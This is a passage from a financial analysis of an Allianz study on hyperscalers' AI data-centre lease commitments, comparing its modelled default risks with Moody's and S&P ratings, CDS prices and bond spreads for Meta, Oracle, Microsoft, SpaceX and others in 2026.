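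A repeat would be more serious with the larger debts of 2026. After a 10-point rise in share volatility, the invented company's distance to default is 3.2 if it owes $5 billion and 2.4 if it owes $12.5 billion. Its modelled chance of default within five years is 0.08 percent with the smaller debt and 0.85 percent with the larger one.

The comparison has two weaknesses. SpaceX had no listed shares in 2022, so its results for that year cannot come from its own share price. More importantly, none of the eight companies defaulted, and technology shares later recovered. The episode confirms that the models react strongly to volatility, but it is weaker evidence that volatile shares put these companies' lenders at risk.

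### Do the commitments weaken the companies as much as Allianz thinks?

Allianz's main argument is that the companies have already committed to the debt, which will reach their balance sheets as the leases begin, while the share prices that make it look small can fall within a quarter.

Events in 2026 partly support this. MSCI reports that technology shares sold off on 23 July after results from Alphabet and Tesla, as investors worried about AI spending and negative free cash flow, and that Meta's results brought a similar reaction on 29 July. Allianz Trade's *Our latest reports* describes, in its entry for 25 November, an AI sell-off that had accelerated and spread to other sectors. The companies' lease commitments did not shrink when their shares fell. In July, however, the credit market reacted much less than the stock market. MSCI considers that reasonable because default remains extremely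 remote for all hyperscalers except Oracle.

The commitments pay for data centres and computing capacity, which should earn money, but leverage still rises sharply when these are counted as assets. If Meta's assets are worth $1.2 trillion, adding $279 billion of leases to its debt raises its leverage from 6.8 percent of asset value to about 29 percent. Counting the leased data centres as assets worth the same $279 billion lowers that to 24 percent, still more than three times the starting figure. The data centres would also be worth much less in a slump, when lenders would most need their value.

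Customer contracts are a better defence for the companies that sell cloud computing. In June 2025, Microsoft had $375 billion of revenue still to come from signed contracts, four times its $92.7 billion of leases that had not yet started. That revenue also has to cover staff, power and existing data centres, and the total for leases not yet started has since grown to $329.1 billion.

Much of the demand also comes from one customer. According to the website mts.kg, OpenAI has agreed to spend $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $38 billion with Amazon, as part of $1.15 trillion of commitments to seven companies. On paper, Oracle's contract is more than enough to cover the $260 billion of future leases that The Next Web reported for it, but Oracle's ability to pay for those leases then depends heavily on OpenAI's ability to pay Oracle. Meta earns its money mainly from advertising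 and has few such contracts to offset its leases.

The companies' incomes are another reason to doubt the modelled grades. Microsoft (2026) reported operating income of $40.6 billion for the quarter to June, or about $162 billion a year. Its uncommenced leases equal about two years of that income and run for up to 20 years. If the payments were spread evenly over 15 years, they would come to about $22 billion a year, or 14 percent of operating income at the current rate. A fall of at least four notches looks harsh for a company in that position.

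Allianz Global Investors, Allianz's asset manager, also disagrees with the direction of the study's results. It sees no significant deterioration in the hyperscalers' underlying credit quality and attributes the weakness in their bonds and shares to investors' concerns about AI spending.

Lenders to Apple or Oracle would also learn little about their own risk from the study's average CDS fee of about 50 basis points. The Japanese bank MUFG (2026) put Oracle's fee at about 189 in July, compared with 51 for an index of investment-grade companies. If Oracle's fee was near 189 when Allianz took its average, the other seven companies averaged only about 30.

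The warning is therefore more convincing for Meta and Oracle than for Microsoft. Microsoft earns enough to cover its leases, and customers have contracted for much of its capacity. Meta has almost no free cash flow left and few customer contracts, while Oracle depends on a single large customer. The direction of Allianz's result seems right for both, even if Ba is too low a grade for a company with Meta's earnings.

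### Would AI profits make lenders safer?

Allianz writes that AI profits, even if they arrive, would do little to narrow credit spreads. For the strongest companies, this follows almost directly from arithmetic. With $12.5 billion of five-year debt and 30 percent asset volatility, the invented company has a modelled spread of 0.35 basis points, so higher profits could lower it by no more than that.

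Riskier companies' spreads have more room to fall. With 40 percent volatility and debt due in ten years, the same company has a spread of 36 basis points. The next table shows how success or failure in AI would change that spread.

| Outcome | Modelled spread, basis points |
|---|---|
| AI investment fails and assets lose 20 percent of their value | 51 |
| No change | 36 |
| AI succeeds and assets gain 20 percent | 26 |
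| AI succeeds, assets gain 20 percent and volatility falls to 35 percent | 10 |

Failure adds 15 basis points to the spread and success removes 10, so lenders do lose more from failure than they gain from success, as Allianz says. But a reduction of 10 is not negligible, since it equals the average increase Allianz finds from recognising the leases. Steady AI profits would probably also make the company's value less uncertain, and the spread would then fall by 26. Allianz's claim is therefore plausible for Microsoft or Apple but doubtful for Oracle, whose volatile shares are the main reason for its weak result.

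If the companies used the money to repay debt, lenders would gain more than the table shows. The companies might instead treat success as a reason to build and borrow more, which would cancel some of the gain.

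## Comparing the result with agency ratings

Allianz's models rate Meta Ba, below investment grade, when they include its off-balance-sheet commitments. Moody's rates Meta Aa3 and S&P rates it at the equivalent AA-, eight notches above the middle of the Ba range. The agencies already know about the leases, so the gap must come mainly from how the agencies judge them.

### Ratings in early December 2026

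Agencies attach an outlook to each rating. S&P's negative outlook on Meta means that a downgrade is possible within two years but not imminent (IANS, *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns*, 2026).

The table combines Moody's February list, the S&P ratings in The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* (2026), and later announcements. SpaceX received its first ratings in June, days after its shares began trading, according to 信報財經新聞's *SpaceX獲標普穆迪惠譽投資級評級*. The month in brackets is when an agency or a news report last confirmed the rating.

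| Company | Moody's | S&P | Changes since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Aaa, stable (February) | AAA, stable (September) | No reported change |
| Alphabet | Aa2, stable (February) | AA+, stable (September) | No reported change |
| Amazon | A1, positive (February) | AA, stable (September) | No reported change |
| Meta | Aa3, stable (February) | AA-, negative (October) | S&P lowered the outlook from stable on 30 October |
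| SpaceX | Baa1, stable (June) | BBB, stable (June) | First ratings in June |
| Oracle | Baa2, negative (November) | BBB-, stable (September) | S&P cut the rating from BBB on 9 July and moved the outlook from negative to stable |
| Apple and Nvidia | Roughly Aaa to A | Roughly AAA to A | – |

S&P's stable outlooks for Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon date from the first half of the year. Moody's affirmed Meta's rating on 27 February, according to Insider Monkey's *Meta Platforms Inc. (META)*. The ranges for Apple and Nvidia are inferred from the Allianz study, which found that both companies' modelled grades broadly match their formal ratings. Neither company is a hyperscaler, and the agencies' hyperscaler reports do not cover them.

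The two agencies disagree most about Amazon, which S&P rates two notches higher than Moody's does. In February Moody's was considering an upgrade that would have narrowed the gap.

The companies' commitments more than quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, but the table shows only one downgrade, of Oracle by one notch. Agency ratings have changed far less in response than the Allianz models' results.

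### How an agency reaches a rating

Analysts first assess how steady the company's income is, how many customers it depends on, and how easily a competitor could take them. They then compare the company's adjusted debt with its EBITDA and forecast free cash flow for the next few years. A committee weighs the results and votes on the rating.

In this section, leverage means adjusted debt divided by yearly EBITDA. Suppose a company has EBITDA of $20 billion, $30 billion of bonds, $10 billion of lease liabilities and $15 billion of spare cash. S&P usually subtracts spare cash, so it would count $25 billion of adjusted debt, for leverage of 1.25. Moody's usually does not, so it would count $40 billion, for leverage of 2.0. If a new data-centre lease adds a $7 billion liability before the building earns anything, S&P's figure rises to 1.6.

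S&P also publishes a downgrade threshold for each company, the leverage above which it would consider lowering the company's rating. *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?* (Nangle, 2026) gives the thresholds for Microsoft and Oracle, and *S&P's negative outlook on Meta underscores the risks* (Estrada, 2026) gives Meta's.

| Company | S&P rating | Downgrade threshold | S&P's forecast |
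|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AAA | About 1 | Well below the threshold |
| Meta | AA- | 1.0 | Could pass 1.0 in 2027 |
| Oracle | BBB- | 4.5 | Peaks at 4.4 by fiscal 2028 |

Microsoft and Meta have nearly the same threshold, although Microsoft's rating is three notches higher. S&P evidently considers Microsoft's business much stronger, since it gives Microsoft a better rating for the same amount of debt.

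S&P expects SpaceX's leverage to peak at only 1.2 in 2028, a little above Meta's threshold, according to 东方财富网's *标普授予SpaceX"BBB"信用评级* (2026). Yet S&P rates SpaceX five notches below Meta because it sees huge capital needs and a weak competitive position in AI. Moody's counted as strengths SpaceX's Starlink satellite network and its importance to the US government, which relies on it for launches.

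### Commitments the agencies already count

S&P and Moody's both add leases to debt. S&P has also begun to add other obligations that "behave like debt", a phrase The DESK quotes from S&P's report. Moody's also counts rent as part of a company's interest costs.

| Commitment | Moody's | S&P |
|---|---|---|
| Leases in force | Adds them | Adds them |
| Uncommenced leases | Adds them when they begin | Includes them in its debt forecasts |
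| Residual value guarantees | May add the likely payment | Decides case by case |
| Guarantees of other companies' debts | Adds fair value if it is material | Decides case by case |
| Power contracts | No standard adjustment | Adds some, including Oracle's |
| Chip and server orders | Counts them in forecast capital spending | Counts them in forecast capital spending |

Chip orders affect a rating mainly through the cash-flow forecast. If a company orders $10 billion of chips for next year, analysts expect $10 billion less free cash flow, and any borrowing to pay for the chips raises forecast debt.

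At the end of 2025, leases that the five hyperscalers had signed but not yet begun equaled 113 percent of their adjusted debt, according to Moody's. That implies adjusted debt of about $586 billion, which would roughly double as the leases began, or rise slightly less after discounting. Moody's expects higher earnings to offset part of the increase.

S&P's treatment of Oracle is harder to follow, but it must be adding most of the company's future leases to debt gradually, as they begin between fiscal 2027 and 2029. PPC Land reports that the agency added $260 billion of these leases and $13 billion of purchase obligations, mainly for power. Adding everything at once to Oracle's $129.5 billion of reported debt would bring the total to about $400 billion. S&P forecasts debt of around 4.5 times EBITDA for the fiscal year ending in May 2027, which would then require EBITDA of about $90 billion.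 Oracle's EBITDA the previous year was only about $30 billion, since its reported debt was about 4.3 times that amount.

S&P may be counting Meta's leases earlier. It expects Meta's leverage to rise from about 0.1 in 2025 to more than 1.0, mainly because of leasing. Meta's operations generate about $127 billion of cash a year, so leverage of 1.0 probably means more than $100 billion of adjusted debt. If Meta's leases began at an even pace, only about $44 billion would have started by the end of 2027. Either S&P expects many of them to start early, or it counts some before they begin.

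The agencies therefore already consider the leases that Allianz calls hidden when they assess these companies. Allianz adds the leases to today's debt all at once, while the agencies add them over several years alongside the income they expect the data centres to earn. Leverage still looks low on current figures. KBRA found that six of its seven AI companies had lease-adjusted leverage below 1.5 in August. The exception is presumably Oracle.

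### Oracle's downgrade

Both Moody's and S&P gave Oracle a negative outlook in July 2025. Moody's already expected AI spending to cause large cash deficits, according to *Moody's revises Oracle's outlook to negative amid AI expansion* (2025). S&P was more optimistic, expecting capital spending of nearly $27 billion in fiscal 2026 and free cash flow of about $1 billion.

Oracle spent most of its fiscal 2026 revenue on capital projects and reported negative free cash flow. In June 2026 it forecast capital spending of $90 billion to $95 billion for fiscal 2027, whereas S&P had expected $60 billion. On 9 July S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB- and admitted in its report that it had "underestimated the scale of the investments required".

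PPC Land reports that S&P's threshold for keeping Oracle at BBB was leverage of 4, and that S&P now expected about 4.5. S&P also forecast a free cash flow deficit of nearly $42 billion in fiscal 2027, up from its previous forecast of $24 billion. The deficit would be larger without advance payments from customers, which Oracle expects to cover up to $25 billion of its capital spending.

Oracle's business had also become riskier. Cloud infrastructure brought in 27 percent of its revenue in fiscal 2026, and S&P expects that share to reach almost 60 percent by fiscal 2028. Oracle's older software business earns steady income from companies that find it difficult to switch. Renting out AI computing requires heavy upfront spending, and S&P sees little to stop competitors from offering the same service.

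OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracted future revenue. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would have to find new tenants for data centres it had leased long-term, probably on worse terms. Oracle's data-centre leases run for 15 to 19 years, while its customers sign for up to five. In an interview for Ranganathan's *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*, the S&P analyst Andrew Chang called this difference an "absolutely key risk". Even if OpenAI pays in full, Oracle will need to renew or replace its customer contracts several times to cover the rent.

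Oracle has tried to limit the damage by selling shares. It issued $5 billion of preferred stock that later converts into ordinary shares, and it planned to sell another $20 billion of equity in 2026. Oracle doesn't have to repay shareholders by a fixed date, so this money covers part of its deficit without adding to its debt. S&P had previously forecast leverage of 4.8 for fiscal 2027, and it credited the two share issues with part of the improvement in that forecast.

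### How far Oracle is from losing investment grade

Oracle is one notch above speculative grade at S&P and two notches above it at Moody's. Fitch rated Oracle BBB in August, the same level as Moody's.

Chang estimated Oracle's leverage at 3.6 in May and expected it to peak at 4.4 during the next two fiscal years, below the 4.5 at which S&P could downgrade the company again. If debt matched the forecast, an EBITDA shortfall of about 2 percent would raise the ratio to 4.5.

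Oracle probably needs the planned share sale to stay below that limit. If its EBITDA grows by half, to $45 billion, borrowing the $20 billion instead of raising it from shareholders would add 0.4 to leverage, taking the peak from 4.4 to about 4.8.

A brief breach might not lead to a downgrade, because S&P's condition is sustained leverage above 4.5. S&P could also downgrade Oracle if it no longer expected positive free cash flow by fiscal 2029 or if it took a negative view of Oracle's AI strategy. But S&P believes Oracle is committed to an investment-grade rating and would sell more shares to protect it.

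Moody's affirmed Oracle's Baa2 rating on 2 November and kept its outlook negative. 东方财富网's *穆迪确认甲骨文"Baa2"高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026) reports that Oracle's free cash flow was minus $35 billion in the year to August, with leverage above 4 by Moody's measure. Oracle planned to raise $10 billion from bonds and $10 billion from shares, and expected this money and its existing cash to last until the AI build-out could finance itself in fiscal 2029. Moody's said the build-out could cost more than $500 billion in total, including chips and leased buildings.

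A cut by S&P alone would not remove Oracle from every investment-grade portfolio. Bloomberg's main corporate bond indices use the middle of the three agencies' ratings, so Oracle would stay in them until Moody's or Fitch also rated it below investment grade. Either agency would have to cut its rating by two notches to do that. Fitch said in February that sustained leverage above 3.5, or above 4 with rents included, would lead to negative rating action. Lindsay Tyler, a credit analyst at Morgan Stanley, described the loss of investment grade as a medium-term risk, not an immediate one.

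A downgrade of Oracle would affect more than the $117 billion of dollar bonds that Nangle counts as eligible for the indices. According to Ranganathan, the terms of $14 billion of debt for a Michigan data-centre campus and the interest rate on a $10 billion credit line depend explicitly on Oracle's rating. A downgrade would therefore raise some of Oracle's costs while it still needed to borrow.

Kevin Koharki, an accounting professor at Purdue University, thinks Oracle no longer qualifies for its investment-grade rating. In *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* (2026), he quotes S&P analysts who acknowledged in July that Oracle's credit measures were not investment grade at the time. The analysts kept the rating because they expected cash to start coming in during the third to fifth years of Oracle's contracts.

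Koharki also argues that S&P's interest forecast is too low. From fiscal 2022 to 2028, S&P expects debt to rise by 412 percent but interest costs by only 271 percent, which implies that the average interest rate falls by about 28 percent. This doesn't prove the forecast is too low, because money borrowed near the end of a year adds to that year's debt but adds little to its interest. The stronger objection is that Oracle keeps its rating because of the cash S&P expects it to earn several years from now, and S&P's forecasts for the company have already been badly wrong once.

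### S&P's forecasts for all six companies

On 27 August, S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) announced a report on Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. The agency expected negative free cash flow at all six in 2026 and 2027 and no recovery until 2029. In its models, it generally assumed that revenue growth would speed up and capital spending growth would slow in 2028.

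S&P had been more hopeful a few months earlier. According to The DESK, S&P then expected cash flow to begin recovering in 2027 or 2028 and capital spending at the five largest cloud companies to reach $1 trillion in 2029. By August, it forecast spending of more than $1.3 trillion by 2027. Adding SpaceX to the group accounts for some of the increase, but S&P also expected spending to reach $1 trillion at least two years sooner than before.

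An S&P outlook dated 3 September put the six companies' spending on data centres and AI at more than $7 trillion from 2025 through 2030. Two days later, Nangle noted in the Financial Times that S&P's credit reports are usually dry, but this one contained emojis and sorted the industry's risks by how much is known about them. S&P's analysts complained that the six "don't quantify their returns on investment on AI". They suggested that the returns might be hard to calculate, or that the companies preferred not to share them.

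The missing figures matter because rating analysts often see confidential company information. If S&P lacks a measured return even with that access, its 2028 turning point is largely an assumption. Nangle thinks it is reasonable to assume that the world's largest companies know what they are doing, but points out how much earnings growth this requires.

Some of the companies are much closer to a downgrade than others. In August S&P considered Alphabet and Microsoft far from their downgrade thresholds, while Amazon and Meta faced pressure on cash flow but still had adequate flexibility, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *S&P, maxi investimenti peseranno sui bilanci delle Big Tech Usa nel 2027*. Using S&P's projections, Nangle judged that Amazon was on course to lose its AA rating by 2027 unless its earnings rose faster or its spending slowed. A rating committee could still decide against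 a downgrade.

S&P acted on Meta first. When it lowered the outlook on 30 October, it published these forecasts:

| Meta, $ billion | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | 140 | More than 225 | 252 |
| Free cash flow | −22 | −71 | −39 |

The three deficits add up to $132 billion. Ma (2026) reports in *AI boom hits a wall on Wall Street* that Meta announced plans in the same week to raise $95 billion in equity. That would cover the deficits for 2026 and 2027 almost exactly, but not the leases.

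S&P also thinks Meta has fewer ways than its competitors to earn money from AI. The others can rent computing capacity to AI developers and business customers, while Meta relies on better advertising tools and new products such as its Muse app. Meta disputes this and says its investments already increase user engagement and advertisers' returns. A one-notch downgrade would leave Meta at A+, five notches above the lowest investment-grade rating.

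Microsoft's recent results are better than S&P's forecast for the group would suggest. Its free cash flow was still positive in the quarter to September, although the company expects capital spending to accelerate.

### Why the agencies and the models disagree

Unlike the agencies' ratios, the Allianz models use share prices directly. Oracle's share price halved between June and early August 2026, which did not change its debt or EBITDA. A similar fall at the invented company from the earlier sections, with $12.5 billion of debt, would raise its modelled five-year chance of default from 0.11 percent to about 0.7 percent, even if its shares became no more volatile.

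The agencies deliberately ignore most such movements. They want ratings to stay steady through ordinary market cycles, partly because many lenders have to sell when a rating falls too far. In June the three agencies gave SpaceX investment-grade ratings with stable outlooks while its shares were falling from a record high, as Euronews' *SpaceX lands investment-grade ratings as shares tumble* (2026) reported. The same fall would raise the estimated risk in the Allianz models.

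The agencies also assume that most of the investment will pay off. S&P compares Oracle's growing debt with its growing EBITDA, so a large increase in debt can leave leverage almost unchanged. Allianz adds the commitments but includes income from the data centres only to the extent that share prices already reflect it. Optimism about AI still affects the models' results, because share prices rise when investors expect AI to succeed, but those results change faster than the agencies' ratings when investors change their minds.

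Meta's planned share sale illustrates the difference. If Meta's EBITDA is about $130 billion a year, raising $95 billion would lower S&P's leverage ratio by about 0.7, which is most of the distance between zero and the downgrade threshold. If Meta's assets are worth $1.2 trillion, the same money would raise their value in a structural model by only about 8 percent and would change the distance to default very little.

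The two methods also have different aims. Moody's states that its ratings do not address market value risk or price volatility. Allianz's main warning is that bond prices will fall, which an unchanged rating does not contradict. Allianz's grade for Meta does conflict with both agencies' ratings, because it implies a much greater risk of default.

S&P's forecasts support a small downgrade for Meta, not a fall to Ba. Meta's leverage, at slightly above 1.0, would still be less than a quarter of Oracle's expected peak, and S&P rates even Oracle as investment grade. The two methods agree more closely on Oracle. Allianz's model-based rating for the company is below its formal rating, and S&P's analysts concede that its current finances would not justify investment grade.

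### What each method could miss

Structural models leave out cash shortages, like Oracle's $42 billion deficit, and managers' possible responses, such as selling shares or delaying construction. Agencies consider both, and they can also judge whether a particular customer is likely to pay.

The agencies' greatest weakness is that they base their forecasts for the six companies on the same assumption, that AI revenue will accelerate in 2028. If it does not, S&P will probably have overestimated earnings at several companies at once, and could have to downgrade them together after share prices have already fallen. S&P has repeatedly raised its spending forecasts, which shows how quickly such projections can go out of date.

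Agencies also have a conflict of interest, because most companies pay for their own ratings. This is a reason to check a lenient decision against other evidence, though it does not show that any particular rating is too high. Allianz's position as a lender is likewise a reason to check its warning.

Neither method can fully account for undisclosed obligations. Mark Habib, S&P's global head for digital infrastructure, told a London roundtable on 19 October that there was probably "more (debt) out there that we are not seeing", according to EconoTimes' *S&P Has Not Estimated Additional Hyperscaler AI Debt Exposure* (2026). He was referring to deals in which a hyperscaler in effect guarantees a large data-centre project or supports a smaller AI company. Some of these obligations may appear in neither the companies' accounts nor the transactions that S&P rates, and the agency has no estimate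 of their size.

Habib still saw no need to change any ratings at that point, and named disappointing profits as the main risk to the ratings. Eleven days later S&P lowered Meta's outlook, though not its rating. Bonds linked to AI had already been falling, and someone at the roundtable asked whether investors saw more risk than S&P's ratings reflected. Habib answered that the agency saw no major disconnect, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026).

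## Checking the result against bond and CDS prices

Allianz argues that investors have responded to the rising risk but have not fully priced it in. Its evidence is that the companies' average CDS price slightly more than doubled in the year to mid-2026, from about 22 to about 50 basis points, while the average spread in its models rose sixfold when it included the off-balance-sheet commitments. But the modelled spread seems to start close to zero, so even a small increase in basis points would produce a large multiple.

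### Comparing levels as well as multiples

Recognising the leases adds only about 10 basis points to the average modelled spread, according to Allianz. If the leases account for the whole sixfold rise, the starting spread *s* satisfies 6*s* = *s* + 10, so the spread is about 2 basis points before the leases are included and 12 after.

| Average spread, basis points | Before | After | Increase | Multiple |
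|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDS price, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 22 | 50 | 28 | 2.3 |
| Modelled spread, without and with leases (inferred) | 2 | 12 | 10 | 6 |

The modelled spreads are inferred, because Allianz's summary gives the multiple but not the levels. If they are right, the market price in mid-2026 was already about four times the modelled spread with the leases included, and had risen by nearly three times as many basis points as the model's.

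The sixfold rise might instead cover the whole year and so include the growth in ordinary debt. The modelled average would then have had to start at about 8 basis points and rise by 42 to reach 50. Leases would account for 10 of the 42, and the remaining 32 would be more than Allianz's stress test adds. The market price was therefore probably higher than the modelled one in this case too.

On Allianz's own figures, investors added more to the price of default protection than the models add for the leases. This weakens the argument that investors have underestimated the commitments. It does not prove that lenders earn enough, since the models leave out sudden failures and the difficulty of selling a bond quickly.

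The average of 50 basis points is hard to reconcile with prices for individual companies. On 17 July, MUFG put the yearly cost of five-year protection at 189 basis points for Oracle and 158 for SpaceX. It labels four other prices only by S&P rating, and those ratings match Meta (76), Alphabet (57), Amazon (57) and Microsoft (48). These six prices add up to 585, but with an average of 50, all eight companies together would total only 400.

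Nvidia's price was about 45 in early July, and Apple's was the lowest in the group, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026). The six companies other than Oracle and SpaceX therefore averaged a little over 50. Allianz may have left those two out, used a median, or taken its prices before the July increases. If it left them out, Oracle's price cannot be the reason the average doubled.

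### CDS prices since the study

CDS prices have risen a good deal since Allianz published its study in September. 张's *SpaceX债券遭抛售、CDS飙至新高，400亿借贷计划引发市场担忧* gives figures for 7 October, drawing on the Financial Times and Bloomberg. A week later, Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026) reported record prices for Oracle, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia. Duprey's *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default* (2026) gives the late-November price for SpaceX, and 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换利差升至历史新高* (2026) gives the December price for Oracle.

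| Five-year CDS, basis points | July 2026 | October 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 189 | 288 | 385 (4 December) |
| SpaceX | 158 | 194 | 296 (25 November) |
| Meta | 76 | Record high | – |
| Alphabet | 57 | Record high | – |
| Amazon | 57 | Record high | – |
| Microsoft | 48 | Near its record | – |
| Nvidia | 45 | 81, then a record high | – |
| Apple | Below 45 | – | – |

(Data firms' prices for the same contract can differ by several basis points.)

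Dividing a CDS price by the share of their money that lenders would lose in a default gives a rough yearly chance of default. If lenders recover 40 percent, Oracle's price of 385 implies 6.4 percent a year, or about 27 percent over five years. SpaceX's price implies about 22 percent, and the mid-2026 average of 50 implies 4 percent. (The same method gives 67 percent for the cloud company CoreWeave, close to the 68 percent Duprey reports.)

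These percentages overstate the real chance of default, because sellers of protection also charge for taking the risk. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with Allianz's view that default is remote at all eight companies. Duprey cites a report by the trade publication International Financing Review that the prices for Oracle and SpaceX imply ratings well below investment grade, though both companies still have investment-grade ratings.

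Duprey considers SpaceX safer than Oracle. SpaceX had $93.5 billion of cash and $65.5 billion of total liabilities at the end of its first quarter as a public company. Oracle had $36.4 billion of cash and $155.9 billion of debt at the end of August, and its chief financial officer declined to say when free cash flow would turn positive.

### What "under 1 percent" and "around 2 percent" measure

Allianz says returns are too low, at under 1 percent a year on five-year bonds and around 2 percent on ten-year bonds. These figures must be spreads over government debt. An Oracle bond due in 2031, for example, had a spread of about 180 basis points in August and a full yield of 6.23 percent, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Is There Really Carnage in Hyperscaler Credit?* (2026).

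The five-year figure is still plausible for most of the group, but the ten-year figure matches only the weaker companies. 财联社's *AI信贷市场已现“恐慌迹象”？* (2026) reports that MUFG put the spread on SpaceX's ten-year bond at 192 basis points in mid-July, and that an Oracle bond due in 2036 had a spread of 205 a few days later. Meta paid a spread of 98 basis points on thirty-year debt in October 2025. If the six stronger companies paid 100 on ten-year debt, the average for all eight would be about 125, well below 2 percent.

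A company's credit curve plots the spreads on its bonds against their maturities. SpaceX's curve was steep from the start and became steeper within a month.

| SpaceX bond | Spread at issue, 23 June | Spread on 17 July | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 110 | 142 | 32 |
| 7 years | 130 | 170 | 40 |
| 10 years | 140 | 192 | 52 |
| 20 years | 165 | 234 | 69 |
| 30 years | 175 | 238 | 63 |

Lenders charge more for longer loans because the company's value has more time to fall, as in the structural models. Repayment of a thirty-year loan to SpaceX also depends on earnings from data centres and satellites well into the 2050s. MUFG adds that technology companies have sold so many ten- to forty-year bonds that buyers want a discount to take them.

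Allianz warned that the higher spreads on long bonds could reach shorter ones, and SpaceX's prices suggest that this has begun. Between July and 7 October, the spread on its thirty-year bond barely changed, ending at 236, while its five-year CDS price rose from 158 to 194. By late November the CDS price was 296. Investors who had mainly worried about default in the 2040s and 2050s now want much more compensation for the risk of default in the next five years.

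### The record of bond sales

The five hyperscalers' bond sales rose from $20 billion in 2024 to $109 billion in 2025, with about $90 billion of that in the last four months of the year. They sold another $152 billion in the first four and a half months of 2026, according to *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk* (Eufinger and Sakasai, 2026). JP Morgan had predicted $300 billion for 2026, IFR reported. By S&P's mid-year count, the hyperscalers and related companies were on course for $400 billion.

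| Date | Borrower | Amount | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Oracle | $18bn | – |
| October 2025 | Meta | $30bn | 98 basis points over Treasuries for 30 years, 110 for 40 years |
| November 2025 | Alphabet | $25bn | – |
| February 2026 | Oracle | $30bn | – |
| February 2026 | Alphabet | – | Included a 100-year bond, the first from a technology company in decades |
| June 2026 | SpaceX | $25bn | 110 basis points for 5 years, 175 for 30 years |
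| September 2026 | Amazon | $5.7bn | Its first bond in sterling |
| October 2026 (planned) | SpaceX | $40bn | $30bn of bonds and a $10bn bank loan, to buy Nvidia chips |

Short-term bonds made up 46 percent of hyperscaler bond sales after mid-2026, up from 30 percent in the first half, according to Goldman Sachs figures that 张 reports. The companies also borrowed more in yen, Australian dollars and sterling, which brought in new buyers. They sold no highly rated dollar bonds in September.

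Heavy borrowing has made technology a large part of the bond market. The sector accounts for 10.5 percent of US corporate bonds, compared with 18 percent for banks, according to Bloomberg data in 张's article. Eufinger and Sakasai expect technology's share of the investment-grade market to reach about 17 percent within two years, and the five hyperscalers alone could pass 5 percent of the index by the end of 2026. They put all AI-related debt at about 15 percent of the market already, though that probably includes borrowers outside the technology sector. Oracle is the largest borrower outside finance in Bloomberg's investment-grade index, according to 赵's *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*.

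### Is it only Oracle?

Michael Lebowitz, a portfolio manager at RIA Advisors, argued in August that the strain was overwhelmingly at Oracle. A chart of hyperscaler CDS prices that worried some investors showed a jump from 115 to 162 basis points, but Oracle's price had risen from below 50 to about 200. Bond spreads at the other four hyperscalers had stayed fairly flat since the start of 2025, at or below the average for AA-rated bonds.

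In Advisor Perspectives' *Hidden Debt*, Lebowitz then asked whether Nikkei's count of $1.65 trillion in commitments changed this conclusion. Including the commitments raised Oracle's debt to more than ten times its shareholders' equity and Meta's from 0.36 to 2.08 times, while the other three companies' ratios were near 1. Lebowitz kept the original view, arguing that bond investors read the notes to the accounts, so spreads already reflect the commitments.

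The objection to the word "hidden" is fair, and Oracle's prices are certainly in a different range from Microsoft's. But CDS prices do not support calling the other four companies calm. In July, protection on Meta cost 76 basis points, compared with 51 for the index of investment-grade companies, although Meta's rating is three notches above the index's average of A-. Protection on Microsoft, which has the highest possible rating, cost almost as much as the index. In October, CDS prices for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia reached record highs, with Nvidia's up 80 percent in three months.

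### Supply or credit quality?

A large supply of new bonds can widen spreads even if nobody thinks the borrower has become riskier. Many funds limit how much they lend to one company or sector, so they buy more only at a discount, or sell older bonds to make room. Between 1 September and 14 November 2025, while the five hyperscalers were selling $81 billion of dollar bonds, spreads widened by 48 basis points at Oracle, 15 at Meta and 10 at Alphabet. These Bank of America figures appear in *Hyperscaler bond spreads widen as tech giants issue $121bn in debt* (2025).

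Meta's bond and CDS prices also support this explanation. A bond and a CDS on the same company carry nearly the same default risk, but only the bond market has to absorb billions of dollars of new debt. According to S&P Global's *Not All Investment‑Grade Tech Credit Trades the Same* (2026), Meta's five-year bonds paid up to 37 basis points more than its CDS, and the gap persisted as both spreads moved. Oracle's gap was far less stable and sometimes reversed.

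MUFG also found that technology spreads had moved away from the wider market in dollars, where the companies borrow most, but had broadly followed it in euros and sterling. A company is as likely to default on a euro bond as on a dollar bond, so the difference suggests that the supply of bonds affects spreads. But the indices for each currency include different technology companies, which weakens this evidence.

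New bond supply has not pushed up spreads everywhere. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted a forecast that continued hyperscaler borrowing could widen the average investment-grade spread from 85 to 95 basis points. The borrowing continued, but MUFG put the average at 76 basis points in July 2026.

Hedging also affects CDS prices. A bank that lends to Meta or signs other long-term contracts with it may buy protection to stay within its own limits, whatever it thinks of Meta's prospects. In a Treasury & Risk article (2026), Andrew Weinberg of the hedge fund Saba Capital described many buyers as "captive flow" of this kind. The CDS market for these companies is also small. After offsetting trades, contracts covered only about $895 million of Alphabet's debt and $687 million of Meta's in February, according to The Star's *AI boom sparks Big Tech debt fears, derivatives market surges* (2026).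 A few large buyers could move such prices, so a rise from 22 to 50 should be interpreted with caution.

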